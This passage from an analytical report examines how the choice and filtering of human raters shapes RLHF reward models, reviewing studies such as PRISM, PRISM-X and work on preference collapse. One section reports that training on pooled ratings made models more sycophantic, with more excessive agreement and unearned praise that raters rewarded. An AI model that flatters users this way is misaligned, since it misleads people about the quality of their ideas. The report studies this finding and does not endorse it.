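inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that person's scores

A rater who scores every privacy request between 20 and 30 but uses the whole scale elsewhere has a ratio near 0, while one whose privacy scores are as scattered as a random sample of scores has a ratio of about 1. Most people had ratios below 1, so their scores had some structure. But the measure can penalise careful judgement, because a rater who distinguishes between mild and serious privacy requests will look less consistent than one who gives them all similarly low scores.

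This ratio is the basis for the finding that filtering changed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of requests. The researchers simulated panels of five, counting a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They compared panels from the whole pool with panels from only the more consistent half, so the filter removed half the raters, not just a few bad ones. In the appendix, 17 verdicts flip when the more consistent half votes alone, but 11 flip when the less consistent half does. Verdicts from five-person panels are unstable anyway, so without a comparison with a random half, it is hard to tell how many flips are due to raters' inconsistency.

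*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation and argues that statistical methods for cleaning data often mistake real differences of opinion for error. This can happen whenever a company judges raters by how often they agree with others. The paper adds that raters may already suppress their own views for fear of not being paid, in which case high agreement is weak evidence of real consensus.

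Disagreement between two people looks the same whether they hold different values or one of them is clicking at random, so either can be mistaken for the other. Asking the same person again helps to distinguish them, because someone with an unusual view will usually repeat it, while someone without a view often won't. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a job costing $5,000. That seems cheap for a company already paying to recruit a wider pool, since otherwise it can't tell whether the new raters have added different opinions or more noise.

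### Whom does a quality filter remove?

Filtering out inconsistent raters might make a diverse pool less diverse. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether demographics, politics or psychological traits predicted inconsistency among 97 PluriHarms raters, and none did at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They conclude that inconsistency isn't confined to particular groups.

A study of 97 people is too small to establish that filtering out inconsistent raters is neutral. Women's inconsistency ratios were 0.044 higher than men's. That difference is small in itself and could easily be chance, but it is about half the standard deviation between raters. If it were real, removing the less consistent half of raters would remove roughly 60 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men.

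The filter did disproportionately remove lenient opinions. The less consistent half of raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Removing these raters improves the data if they were lenient because they weren't paying attention, but it makes the chatbot stricter than the public would want if they were making finer distinctions or sincerely considered fewer requests harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

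DICES shows what happened with an actual filter. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their 123 raters, for example because they had worked suspiciously fast or had given every conversation the same label. The paper gives the make-up of the pool before and after:

| | Recruited | Kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 47 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 57 | 8% |
| Black | 29 | 23 | 21% |
| White | 30 | 25 | 17% |
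| Asian | 26 | 21 | 19% |
| Latine | 22 | 22 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 13 | 19% |
| Gen Z | 56 | 49 | 13% |
| Millennial | 36 | 28 | 22% |
| Gen X and older | 31 | 27 | 13% |

The filter removed men almost three times as often as women, a gap that would arise by chance less than one time in 20. The pool began with equal numbers of men and women and ended up 55 per cent female. The filter removed no Latine raters and similar shares of the other ethnic groups. The men may have been more careless, but the rule about identical labels would also exclude someone who honestly considered all 350 conversations safe, and the experts' disagreements with the majority show that ordinary raters often see no danger where professionals do. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from error.

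### Could working conditions change the ratings?

The same person might also judge differently when exhausted or distressed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose raters make 20 per cent of their choices under such strain, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. An even split would become 53 to 47 in its favour (0.20 × 15 = 3). Collecting more ratings under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift, and training could amplify it.

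So far this is only a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose those numbers for illustration, and they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of such a shift in people who rate chatbots' answers. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. Their paper sets out five predictions and a plan for a pilot study. Testing the most direct prediction, that raters increasingly prefer validating answers as they see more distressing material, requires records that only the companies hold.

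If working conditions affect ratings, comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Raters in one country often work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same material, so a difference that looks cultural could come from the job. To separate the two, a company could compare raters from the same country who work under different conditions.

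## Does changing who rates change the trained model?

Groups of raters can differ in ways that don't affect the trained chatbot, as when one group gives every answer a higher score. To find out which differences do affect it, researchers have begun to train models on different people's ratings and compare the results. They find that the choice of raters does change the model, usually by a modest amount. But none of their experiments on chatbots isolates the effect of a wider pool, and one suggests that adding some kinds of rater could make a chatbot score worse.

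### Letting different groups choose a chatbot

Much of this work relies on *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. They tried to match the US and UK groups, of about 300 people each, to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants wrote their own messages, some about anything they liked, some about their values and some about a subject that people around them would argue over. Up to four of 21 chatbots replied to each opening message. Participants scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100, with no guidelines on what made a reply good. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies.

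Kirk and colleagues say the ideal experiment would be to train a chatbot on the ratings of, say, 100 American men and then measure how well it served American women. They considered this beyond the scope of their paper and instead ran a simulation with the 21 existing chatbots. They drew a random group of people from the US sample, found the chatbot with the highest average score in that group, and supposed that everyone had to use it. Then they looked up how the whole sample, and subgroups within it, had scored that chatbot. They repeated the draw many times to compare representative groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people with groups of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

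Smaller groups were more likely to choose a chatbot that suited the population badly. Groups of men made worse choices for the population than representative groups of the same size. But groups of 100 white people made better choices for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100, though their choices left non-white people worse off. The UK sample gave similar results.

Sampling noise could explain the seemingly paradoxical result for white raters. Suppose that 70 per cent of a population is white and scores chatbot X four points above chatbot Y on average, while everyone else scores Y two points above X. X is then 2.2 points ahead in the whole population (0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 2). If the gap between the two scores varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average from any 100 people has a standard error of about 3. A hundred white raters would pick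 X about 91 per cent of the time, and a hundred representative raters only about 77 per cent. The white group picks the chatbot with the higher population average more often because its average preference for X is larger relative to the noise, but the other 30 per cent of people then get the chatbot they prefer much less often. A thousand representative raters would pick X 99 per cent of the time, which would remove the white group's advantage but wouldn't help the people who prefer Y.

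No chatbot suited most people. In the US sample, the most popular one won at most 45 per cent of the time against three randomly chosen others, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Disagreement between people doesn't explain all of this, since one person can prefer different chatbots for different questions.

The simulation also can't show how much of the difference between groups comes from their values, because the groups talked about different things. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people asked more about elections and travel. A group might prefer a chatbot because it handles that group's usual subjects well, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from a real difference in preferences. The same problem arises in training if raters write their own prompts, because a wider pool then changes the questions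 in the data as well as the ratings.

Ranking finished chatbots may also be a less sensitive test of whether the choice of raters matters than training a chatbot on their ratings. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares ratings by ordinary crowdworkers with ratings by screened experts. The two pools often disagreed about individual answers but ranked the chatbots in the same order on both datasets it examines. It warns that the rankings would probably differ if more than a handful of models were compared. That fits PRISM, where the chatbot Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants from Africa, though some of this movement must be noise, because any two chatbots competed only about 14 times in a random group of 100 participants. Even when changing the raters doesn't change the ranking, it can affect training, because a reward model learns from the individual comparisons.

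### Training on one group's ratings at a time

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did train models on different groups' ratings, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts were about gender, and many were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The answers came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Everyone's five answers came from the same set of 1,761, so differences in subject matter can't explain the gaps between groups, though they might in PRISM.

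The table shows the statistically significant gaps. The last column gives the share of the group that would agree with the statement if half of the comparison group did.

| Statement | Group | Compared with | Ratio of odds | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is toxic | Men | Women | 0.82 | 45% |
| The answer is stereotypically biased | Men | Women | 0.79 | 44% |
| The answer is emotionally aware | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
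| The answer is emotionally aware | Black | White | 1.44 | 59% |
| The answer is sensitive | Conservatives | Liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| The answer is sensitive | Black | White | 1.58 | 61% |
| The answer is helpful | Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

Ali and colleagues describe the first gap as men rating answers 18 per cent less toxic, but that figure is a difference in odds. The difference in the share agreeing is about 5 percentage points. Their statistical model includes a term for each rater, so the gaps are more reliable than POPQUORN's. Whether people lived in Germany or the United States made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

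For the training experiment, the researchers used seven small "uncensored" models, which lacked the usual safeguards and had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each comparison, they used DPO to train one copy of a model on one group's ratings and another copy on the same number of ratings from the other group. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored each answer's toxicity anywhere from 0 to 1 and marked the answer as emotionally aware or not.

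Averaged over the seven models, training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, or about five more emotionally aware answers in every hundred. Training on white people's ratings instead of Black people's raised it by 0.046. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Each effect was limited to the quality the raters had judged. For instance, women's toxicity ratings did not make a model more emotionally aware.

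Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. Even the method of combining conflicting ratings made more difference than the raters' gender. But for emotional awareness, training on everyone's ratings gave a gain of only 0.083, and the gaps between political and racial groups were more than half that size.

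### What the group differences mean

Conservative and Black raters found the answers more emotionally aware than liberal and white raters did, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. DPO uses only which answer was rated higher, so a group's tendency to rate all answers more generously doesn't by itself affect training. The difference between the trained models must have another source. The groups may have ranked the answers differently, or the more generous raters may have given so many answers top ratings that their ratings did less to separate good answers from bad ones.

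Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness more as white liberals would, in which case its scores partly reflect their taste. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini about 85 per cent of the time, but two people can't settle whether Black users would find the model trained on Black raters' feedback less emotionally aware. Asking Black users would test this directly, but the experiment didn't do so.

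The agreement between the seven models is decent evidence that the effect doesn't depend on the model, but much weaker evidence that another 138 raters would produce it, because all seven were trained on the same ratings. Only 138 participants were Black, so each side of the racial comparison had at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If those 138 people happened to be unusual, the results for all seven models would be too. This is a real concern because Maurer, Linde and Lapesa found only about half of their demographic patterns in both halves of a much larger pool. Training on two random halves of the same group would have shown how big a difference chance alone can make. Three of the seven models also did little or no better than guessing on a general-knowledge exam, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to the chatbots of late 2026.

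Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive approaches make models safer, but their comparison of groups doesn't support this because they never compared a mixed pool with a narrow one. If the effects of different raters add up in proportion to their numbers, a pool that is half women and half men would produce a model about midway between the women's and the men's. Adding women to an all-male pool would then lower the model's toxicity score, and adding men to an all-female pool would raise it, because widening the pool would move the model towards the raters who join.

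The toxicity score would usually change little, since few companies start with an all-male or all-female pool. On the same assumption, raising the share of women from 50 to 60 per cent would lower the score by 0.0035. Whether a lower score is an improvement depends on whether women noticed insults that men missed or simply tolerated less rudeness.

Including a group's ratings doesn't guarantee that the model will fit that group. Lerner and colleagues trained classifiers, which predict people's judgements and don't write text, on the fairness ratings of one group at a time, such as Democrats. Across the groups they tested, they found no clear trend of classifiers being best at predicting the group they were trained on. However, the groups supplied different amounts of data, which may have hidden such a trend.

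### Training on a diverse pool

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the PRISM ratings and brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, to try them. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already tuned on its own preference data. They trained one version with DPO on PRISM's pooled ratings, and another on the same ratings plus a short code for each rater. The second version learned to adapt to each person using the code. They also tested Llama models without extra training, adding a description of the user to the instructions.

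Each participant wrote the opening message in four conversations, saw a reply from every model without knowing which was which, and picked a favourite. If participants chose at random, each model would win 25 per cent of the time.

| Model | Share of first choices | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, adapted to the individual | 31.8% | 355 characters |
| Trained on PRISM's pooled ratings | 28.5% | 355 characters |
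| Llama without extra training | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Llama with a description of the user | 17.7% | 262 characters |

Among people who picked one of the two models, about 56% preferred the one trained on the pooled ratings to ordinary Llama. After longer conversations, participants rated it 4.3 points higher out of 100 and were willing to pay 33 cents a week more for it. Its advantage was about as large in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which PRISM hadn't specifically asked people to discuss.

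Adapting the model to each person added surprisingly little. The personalised model and the one trained on pooled ratings were participants' first choice at similar rates, and the difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers didn't find the "diversity alignment tax" they had thought possible, in which pooling the ratings of people who want contradictory things gives everyone a worse model. This is good news for anyone who wants to build one chatbot for a varied public, but these participants may have been easy to satisfy with a single model. A prompt often reveals something about its author, so a model trained on pooled ratings can learn what people who ask that sort of question tend to like. People in the same pool can also share most of their tastes.

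One of those shared tastes was for longer replies. As the table shows, the longer a model's replies, the better it did. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. At that rate, the pooled model's 49 extra characters would multiply its odds by roughly 1.25 (1.57 to the power 0.49). Its actual advantage over Llama was 1.31, which suggests that length could account for most of its advantage in first choices. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the individually adapted model kept a significant lead over Llama, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. The preference for length was already in the training data. In the original PRISM ratings, an extra 100 characters went with about 2.7 more points, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to keep their replies to 50 words.

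The PRISM training also made the models more flattering. An automated grader scored replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two trained models scored 0.50 higher than the other two for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and unearned praise, and 0.63 higher for behaving like a friend instead of a tool. They also scored 0.46 higher for specificity, which most users would presumably welcome. Participants rated replies with any of these traits higher, even after an adjustment for length.

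So a varied pool didn't protect the model from sycophancy. Adding people from other backgrounds can dilute a preference peculiar to the first group, but not one that nearly everyone shares. Flattery appeals to people in most countries, so even a perfectly representative sample of the world would probably reward it. Anyone who wants a less sycophantic chatbot needs to change the questions or instructions given to raters, since changing the raters alone is unlikely to be enough.

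*PRISM-X* provides good evidence that people like a model trained on their ratings, but it can't show that the diversity of those ratings helped. The pooled model had thousands of extra ratings and Llama had none. The same number of ratings from 1,500 Americans might have done just as well, and there was no such model in the experiment. The judges had also supplied some of the training data themselves, so their verdict says little about how people outside the pool would react. Even their own verdicts were somewhat noisy. Participants both scored and ranked the four models after each set of conversations, and the model with the highest score was also the one they ranked first only about 69 per cent of the time. (The researchers repeated the experiment with AI-simulated users, who were much worse at predicting an individual's choices.)

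### Matching the pool to a population

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) came closer to comparing one pool with another. They used DPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on ratings from different selections of PRISM's raters. One set of models learned from the full pool, another from the representative US sample, and a third from a panel of 145 people chosen by sortition, the kind of lottery used for citizens' assemblies. The lottery drew on PRISM participants from every country, but the panel had to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, to within a tenth of each group's share.

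The researchers also tried a softer version that keeps everyone's ratings and weights them:

weight of one comparison = rater's chance of selection / number of comparisons from that rater

Raters from groups that PRISM under-represents are more likely to be selected, so they have more influence. Suppose one rater has a 30 per cent chance of selection and supplied 60 comparisons, while another has a 5 per cent chance and supplied 600. The first rater has six times the total influence of the second. Under ordinary DPO, which counts every comparison equally, the second would have ten times the influence of the first.

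Sana and colleagues then compared the models' behaviour with 75 principles that a representative panel of Americans had drawn up for AI, and ranked the models by six methods. The model trained on the 145-person panel came first each time. The model trained on the US sample also ranked above those trained on the weighted and full pools. Weighting the full pool was consistently better than using it unweighted. The gaps grew with model size.

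The widest pool therefore came last. This is not very surprising, since the standard was American and the full pool included people from all over the world. The result shows why the difference between a diverse sample and a representative one matters in practice. A developer who wants to follow the American public's principles may do better with 145 well-chosen people than with ten times as many from around the world. A developer with users in Nairobi and Jakarta would need a different standard, which might well change the ranking.

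The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of the pool's make-up. Each rater's comparisons came from that person's own conversations, so changing the raters changed the prompts, and the pools supplied different amounts of data. Sana and colleagues gave every model the same number of training updates, which only partly fixes this. The weighting corrects both the skewed demographics and the extra influence of people who supplied the most comparisons, so it is hard to tell which correction helped. The researchers also trained on only one panel. Its better result than the US sample's is particularly hard to interpret because some panel members didn't live in the United States. Matching people on seven traits may matter more than nationality, or the result may be due to chance. The quotas also apply to one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right share of women and the right share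 of older people but hardly any older women.

### More raters, or more ratings from each?

A company with money for a fixed number of ratings can collect many from a few people or a few from many. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to prefer more people. With a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many examples each of them rates, because more ratings from the same people never reveal what other people think. For a simple average, the standard formula is

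variance of the error = B / m + W / (m × n)

where m is the number of raters, n is the number of ratings from each, B is the variance between raters and W is the variance among one rater's own ratings. Take 10,000 ratings, and suppose again that a tenth of the variation is between raters, so that B is 0.1 and W is 0.9. Forty raters with 250 ratings each, a pool the size of InstructGPT's, give a standard error of about 0.051. A thousand raters with ten ratings each give about 0.014. The company pays for the same number of ratings and gets an estimate nearly four times as precise.

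This is a strong argument for a larger pool, but only a partial one for a more varied pool. The formula assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people the company cares about. If all thousand come from the same website, the estimate gets closer to the average opinion of that website's users. The formula also leaves out the cost of recruiting and training each person, and it assumes that a newcomer's first ten ratings are as good as an experienced rater's.

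Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PrefMoE* that a larger pool of raters can make a reward model worse. People had watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots moving and judged which robot did better. The researchers trained reward models on the judgments of 10, 25, 50 or 100 of these people, keeping the total number of comparisons the same. An ordinary reward model got worse as the number of people increased, while one that blends several specialised scoring systems barely changed.

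These two results are compatible. The formula describes how accurately a sample reflects a population's average opinion, while Yuan and colleagues studied how well the robot performs its task. More raters bring more varied criteria, such as speed or smoothness, and a single scoring system has to average them. The average can represent people's opinions fairly and still be a poor guide for a robot learning to run. For chatbots, the benefit of a larger pool probably depends on how training handles disagreement. But the experiment changed only the number of raters, not their backgrounds, and people disagree much less about whether a robot is running well than about how to talk about abortion.

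### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a chatbot experiment that varies only the breadth of the rater pool and keeps the prompts, candidate answers and number of ratings the same. Running one wouldn't be especially difficult. A company could have 200 people from its usual source rate ten pairs of answers each, for 2,000 pairs in total. It could then have 200 people from a much wider range of countries and backgrounds rate the same pairs under the same instructions, and train a model on each set of ratings.

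The company would have to repeat this with several narrow pools and several wide ones, because two narrow pools will also produce somewhat different models. Widening the pool matters only if it changes the model more than swapping one narrow pool for another does. New people from both populations should then compare the models without knowing which is which, so that the result doesn't depend on an AI judge or on raters judging models trained on their own ratings. The company would have to test the models for prejudice separately.

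Judging the models might be the main expense. If people preferred the wide-pool model 52 per cent of the time, the company would need about 4,900 independent comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. *PRISM-X* had about 2,000 rounds of first choices, enough to detect a preference of about 53 per cent.

An overall average could also hide effects on prompts where opinion is closely divided or where only some groups would recognise an insult. The company should therefore select plenty of these prompts in advance and report their results separately.

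## What happens to minority preferences when ratings are pooled?

Raters in a varied pool will sometimes disagree, and pooling combines their ratings into one score per answer. Even if one answer scores only slightly higher than another, training can lead the model to give it almost every time. Widening the pool can change which preferences prevail, but some raters will still be in the minority. Researchers have proposed several ways to protect minority preferences. Most require records of who made each choice, and all require deciding how much different people's preferences should count.

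### One question, two groups

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to take a better job in a distant city or stay near ageing parents. Answer A recommends the job and answer B recommends staying. Raters from group 1 choose A 80 per cent of the time, and raters from group 2 choose it only 10 per cent of the time. If the company draws 80 per cent of its raters from group 1 and 20 per cent from group 2, A wins this share of comparisons:

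0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 66 per cent win rate gives A a score that is ln(0.66/0.34), or 0.66, higher than B's. (The win rate and the score difference match by coincidence.) If the company widens the pool until the groups are equal in size, A wins only 45 per cent of comparisons, its score falls to 0.20 below B's, and B becomes the preferred answer. The preference switches to B when group 1's share of the pool drops below 57 per cent.

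The chatbot then trains on these scores, with the usual deduction for drifting from its starting version. If training succeeds completely, the probability of each answer is proportional to

probability at the start × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the deduction. Take β = 0.1 and a chatbot that was equally likely to give either answer at the start. The table shows the result.

| | Narrow pool (80/20) | Wide pool (50/50) |
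|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by A | 66% | 45% |
| A's score minus B's | 0.66 | −0.20 |
| How often the chatbot gives A | 99.9% | 12% |
| Group 1 users who get the answer they prefer | 80% | 27% |
| Group 2 users who get the answer they prefer | 10% | 81% |

Widening the pool helped group 2 but hurt group 1. Whether this is better overall depends on who uses the chatbot. If the two groups are equally common among users, the share of users who get the answer they prefer rises from 45 to 54 per cent. If 80 per cent of users belong to group 1, that share falls from 66 to 38 per cent.

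In both cases the chatbot's behaviour is far more lopsided than the raters' opinions. With β at 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a chatbot trained on the wide pool's ratings would produce B more than 99.99 per cent of the time, even though only 55 per cent of that pool prefer it. Real training stops short of this ideal solution, so these figures indicate the direction in which training pushes and don't predict how a particular chatbot will behave.

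### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider an even closer vote, in which 51 per cent of raters prefer one answer. Without the deduction, the chatbot scores highest by always giving that answer. With the deduction, its answers match the raters' split only if β is 1 and both answers were equally likely at the start.

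They use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a minority opinion practically disappears, and they trace it to the starting model. Suppose the chatbot initially gives B 99 per cent of the time and A 1 per cent. With β at 1, the narrow pool's ratings would raise A only to about 2 per cent, even though raters choose it 66 per cent of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise A to 88 per cent. So a high β preserves the starting model's bias, while a low β exaggerates the majority's lead. Both problems occur even when the reward model's scores reflect the pool perfectly.

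Xiao and colleagues looked for collapse in two small language models. When they generated two replies to the same prompt, the starting model often assigned one a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model rated them more evenly. This is weaker evidence of collapse than it seems, because long texts are much less probable than short ones and a chatbot can word the same recommendation in thousands of ways. A tiny probability for one exact text therefore doesn't mean the chatbot rarely expresses that opinion.

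Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the deduction with a bonus for variety, calculated so that the chatbot's answers match the raters' split. In the example, a chatbot trained on the narrow pool's ratings would produce A 66 per cent of the time and B 34 per cent. In their experiments, on a measure they devised, the mismatch between chatbot and reward model fell by 29 per cent in one model and 41 per cent in the other. Replies also became almost twice as long in one setting.

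Matching the split would raise the share of group 2 users who get the answer they prefer from 10 to 37 per cent, and lower group 1's from 80 to 60. That is arguably fairer, but each user's advice would depend on chance. Matching is plainly a bad idea for factual questions, because if a third of raters fell for a confident but false answer about a medicine, the chatbot would give that answer a third of the time.

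### What a single reward model can't represent

A reward model can't score the same answer to the same prompt differently for different people. It can rank two kinds of answer differently depending on the prompt, and it can use clues in the prompt about who is asking.

A reward model trained only on group 1 would score A 1.39 above B, and one trained only on group 2 would score A 2.20 below B. The model trained on the narrow pool scores A 0.66 above B, which is off by 0.72 for group 1 and by 2.86 for group 2. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that the smaller a group's share of the ratings and the more distinctive its preferences, the larger the error a single reward model must make about it. In their film review example, most of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones, and the trained model wrote very positive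 reviews while ignoring length.

The impossibility result amounts to saying that no single score can satisfy people who want opposite things. How much this matters depends on how often groups of raters disagree, and they will agree on many prompts.

Pooling can also do damage when no group is in the minority. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters, split equally between those who preferred concise, detailed and technical answers. A single reward model predicted their choices 46.9 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Separate reward models for three clusters of ratings reached 67.9 per cent and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 points to 9.6. The paper attributes the single model's poor performance to the dominance of the majority, but its three groups were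 the same size, so the result is better evidence that contradictory ratings can cancel out.

### Pooling as an election

With more than two answers, the outcome also depends on which answers the raters compare. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who would choose it over a rival, averaged over all rivals. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often.

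The Borda count has some surprising consequences. Go back to the narrow pool and add answer C, a badly written version of B. Everyone prefers B to C. Raters who like A best prefer it to both, and the rest prefer both to A. The counts are then:

A: (0.66 + 0.66) / 2 = 0.66

B: (0.34 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.67

C: (0.34 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.17

B's fitted score is now about 0.03 higher than A's, even though two-thirds of raters still think A is the best answer. With β at 0.1, the chatbot would give B 58 per cent of the time, when before it almost never did. The only change is the addition of an answer that nobody ranks first.

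DPO has the same weakness. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that DPO also follows the Borda count, and that more data doesn't help. In one of the paper's examples, raising a third answer's share of the candidate answers from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two. Those two were almost tied, so most rankings would be harder to reverse.

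Raters can also gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. In the example with C, A's supporters could restore its lead by pretending to prefer C to B. If just over 2 per cent of all raters did this, B's count would fall below 0.66. Paid raters who see isolated pairs and don't know what others think would find this hard to do deliberately, but an organised group rating answers on a public website might manage it.

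### Strong feelings and compromises

Pooled comparisons also carry little information about how much an answer matters to anyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to university. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. A minority badly needs the information, but the majority wins the comparisons, so the chatbot stops mentioning the grants. They also proved that anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are, are not enough for any method to reliably work out which answer does the most good on average.

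This isn't always a flaw. A method that gave full weight to strong feelings would let a few people with extreme demands outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be quite dangerous. If disagreements are equally large and random for every answer, pooled comparisons also rank the answers by average benefit.

Shirali and colleagues object that the Borda count promotes mediocrity. In their example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries win, though nobody strongly prefers them. They found a similar pattern in a survey of 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car. When they treated the survey's options as candidate answers, the Borda count put "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else.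 A compromise that few people hate may still be sensible for a chatbot that has to serve everyone, but it is a poor choice if the company could ask users how long they want their summaries.

### Detecting disagreement

If a company knows which answers divide its raters, it can treat those answers differently. Such disagreements are difficult to find in the usual data because each pair of answers often has only one rater.

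In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to judge 150 pairs of answers and estimate how ten people would divide between them. A popular reward model's scores tracked these estimates well for prompts with a single right answer (correlation 0.80) and less well for prompts with several (0.57). The researchers then had a language model judge each training pair ten times, and trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the ten verdicts agreed. This raised the lower correlation to 0.63. Both the test and the new training method rely on guesses about what other people prefer, and three people's guesses may miss the same minority preferences that a narrow pool of raters misses.

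In "Distributional Preference Learning", Siththaranjan and colleagues give each reply a range of scores instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that something missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, affects how people judge the reply. They tested the method on Anthropic's data, which mixes ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25 per cent of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Ranking replies by the bottom of their range cut this to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

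In the example of the job and the parents, this method should flag both A and B as contested, but the company would still have to find out which raters prefer which answer.

### Do reward models fit some groups better than others?

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine publicly available reward models on the PRISM ratings. They measured how often each model's choice of reply matched the rater's, then compared the groups with the highest and lowest agreement for each of nine traits. The table gives the gap in percentage points for six of those traits.

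| Trait | Smallest gap | Largest gap | Average over nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 | 11.6 |
| Proficiency in English | 4.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 |

A 6-point gap between ethnic groups means the reward model mispredicts the preferences of people from the worst-served group on about six more comparisons in every hundred. The difference is small for any one comparison, but training uses the reward model a great many times.

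The religion figures probably overstate the problem. A gap between the best and worst of ten religious groups will be larger by chance than a gap between men and women, especially when some of the ten have few members. The groups also asked different questions, and some may have asked harder ones or rated less consistently. Li and colleagues suggest that uneven recruitment of raters around the world explains the gaps in location, ethnicity and religion. That is plausible, but they couldn't test it because nobody has the records of who rated the training data.

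They also prompted a language model to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, and had a reward model score the answers. Answers written for non-religious people scored higher than those written for any religious group, and answers written for non-binary people scored lower than those for men or women. These scores are for a language model's imitation of each group, and real Muslims or Buddhists might not recognise the opinions attributed to them.

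Li and colleagues' fix, FaRM, retrains the reward model to give equal scores to answers written for different groups, with a penalty for changing the model too much. It cut the average gap across the nine traits from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in another. It also lowered scores on each of four standard tests of reward models by 3 to 11 points. They tried several penalty strengths and reported the one that did best on the test data, so a company that had to choose the strength in advance might get a worse tradeoff.

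The gap between groups can shrink without helping the worst-served group. For example, a reward model that gave every answer the same score would treat all groups equally but be useless. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups the models had served badly and fell slightly for some they had served well, which is more reassuring than a smaller gap alone.

### Combining several ratings of one answer

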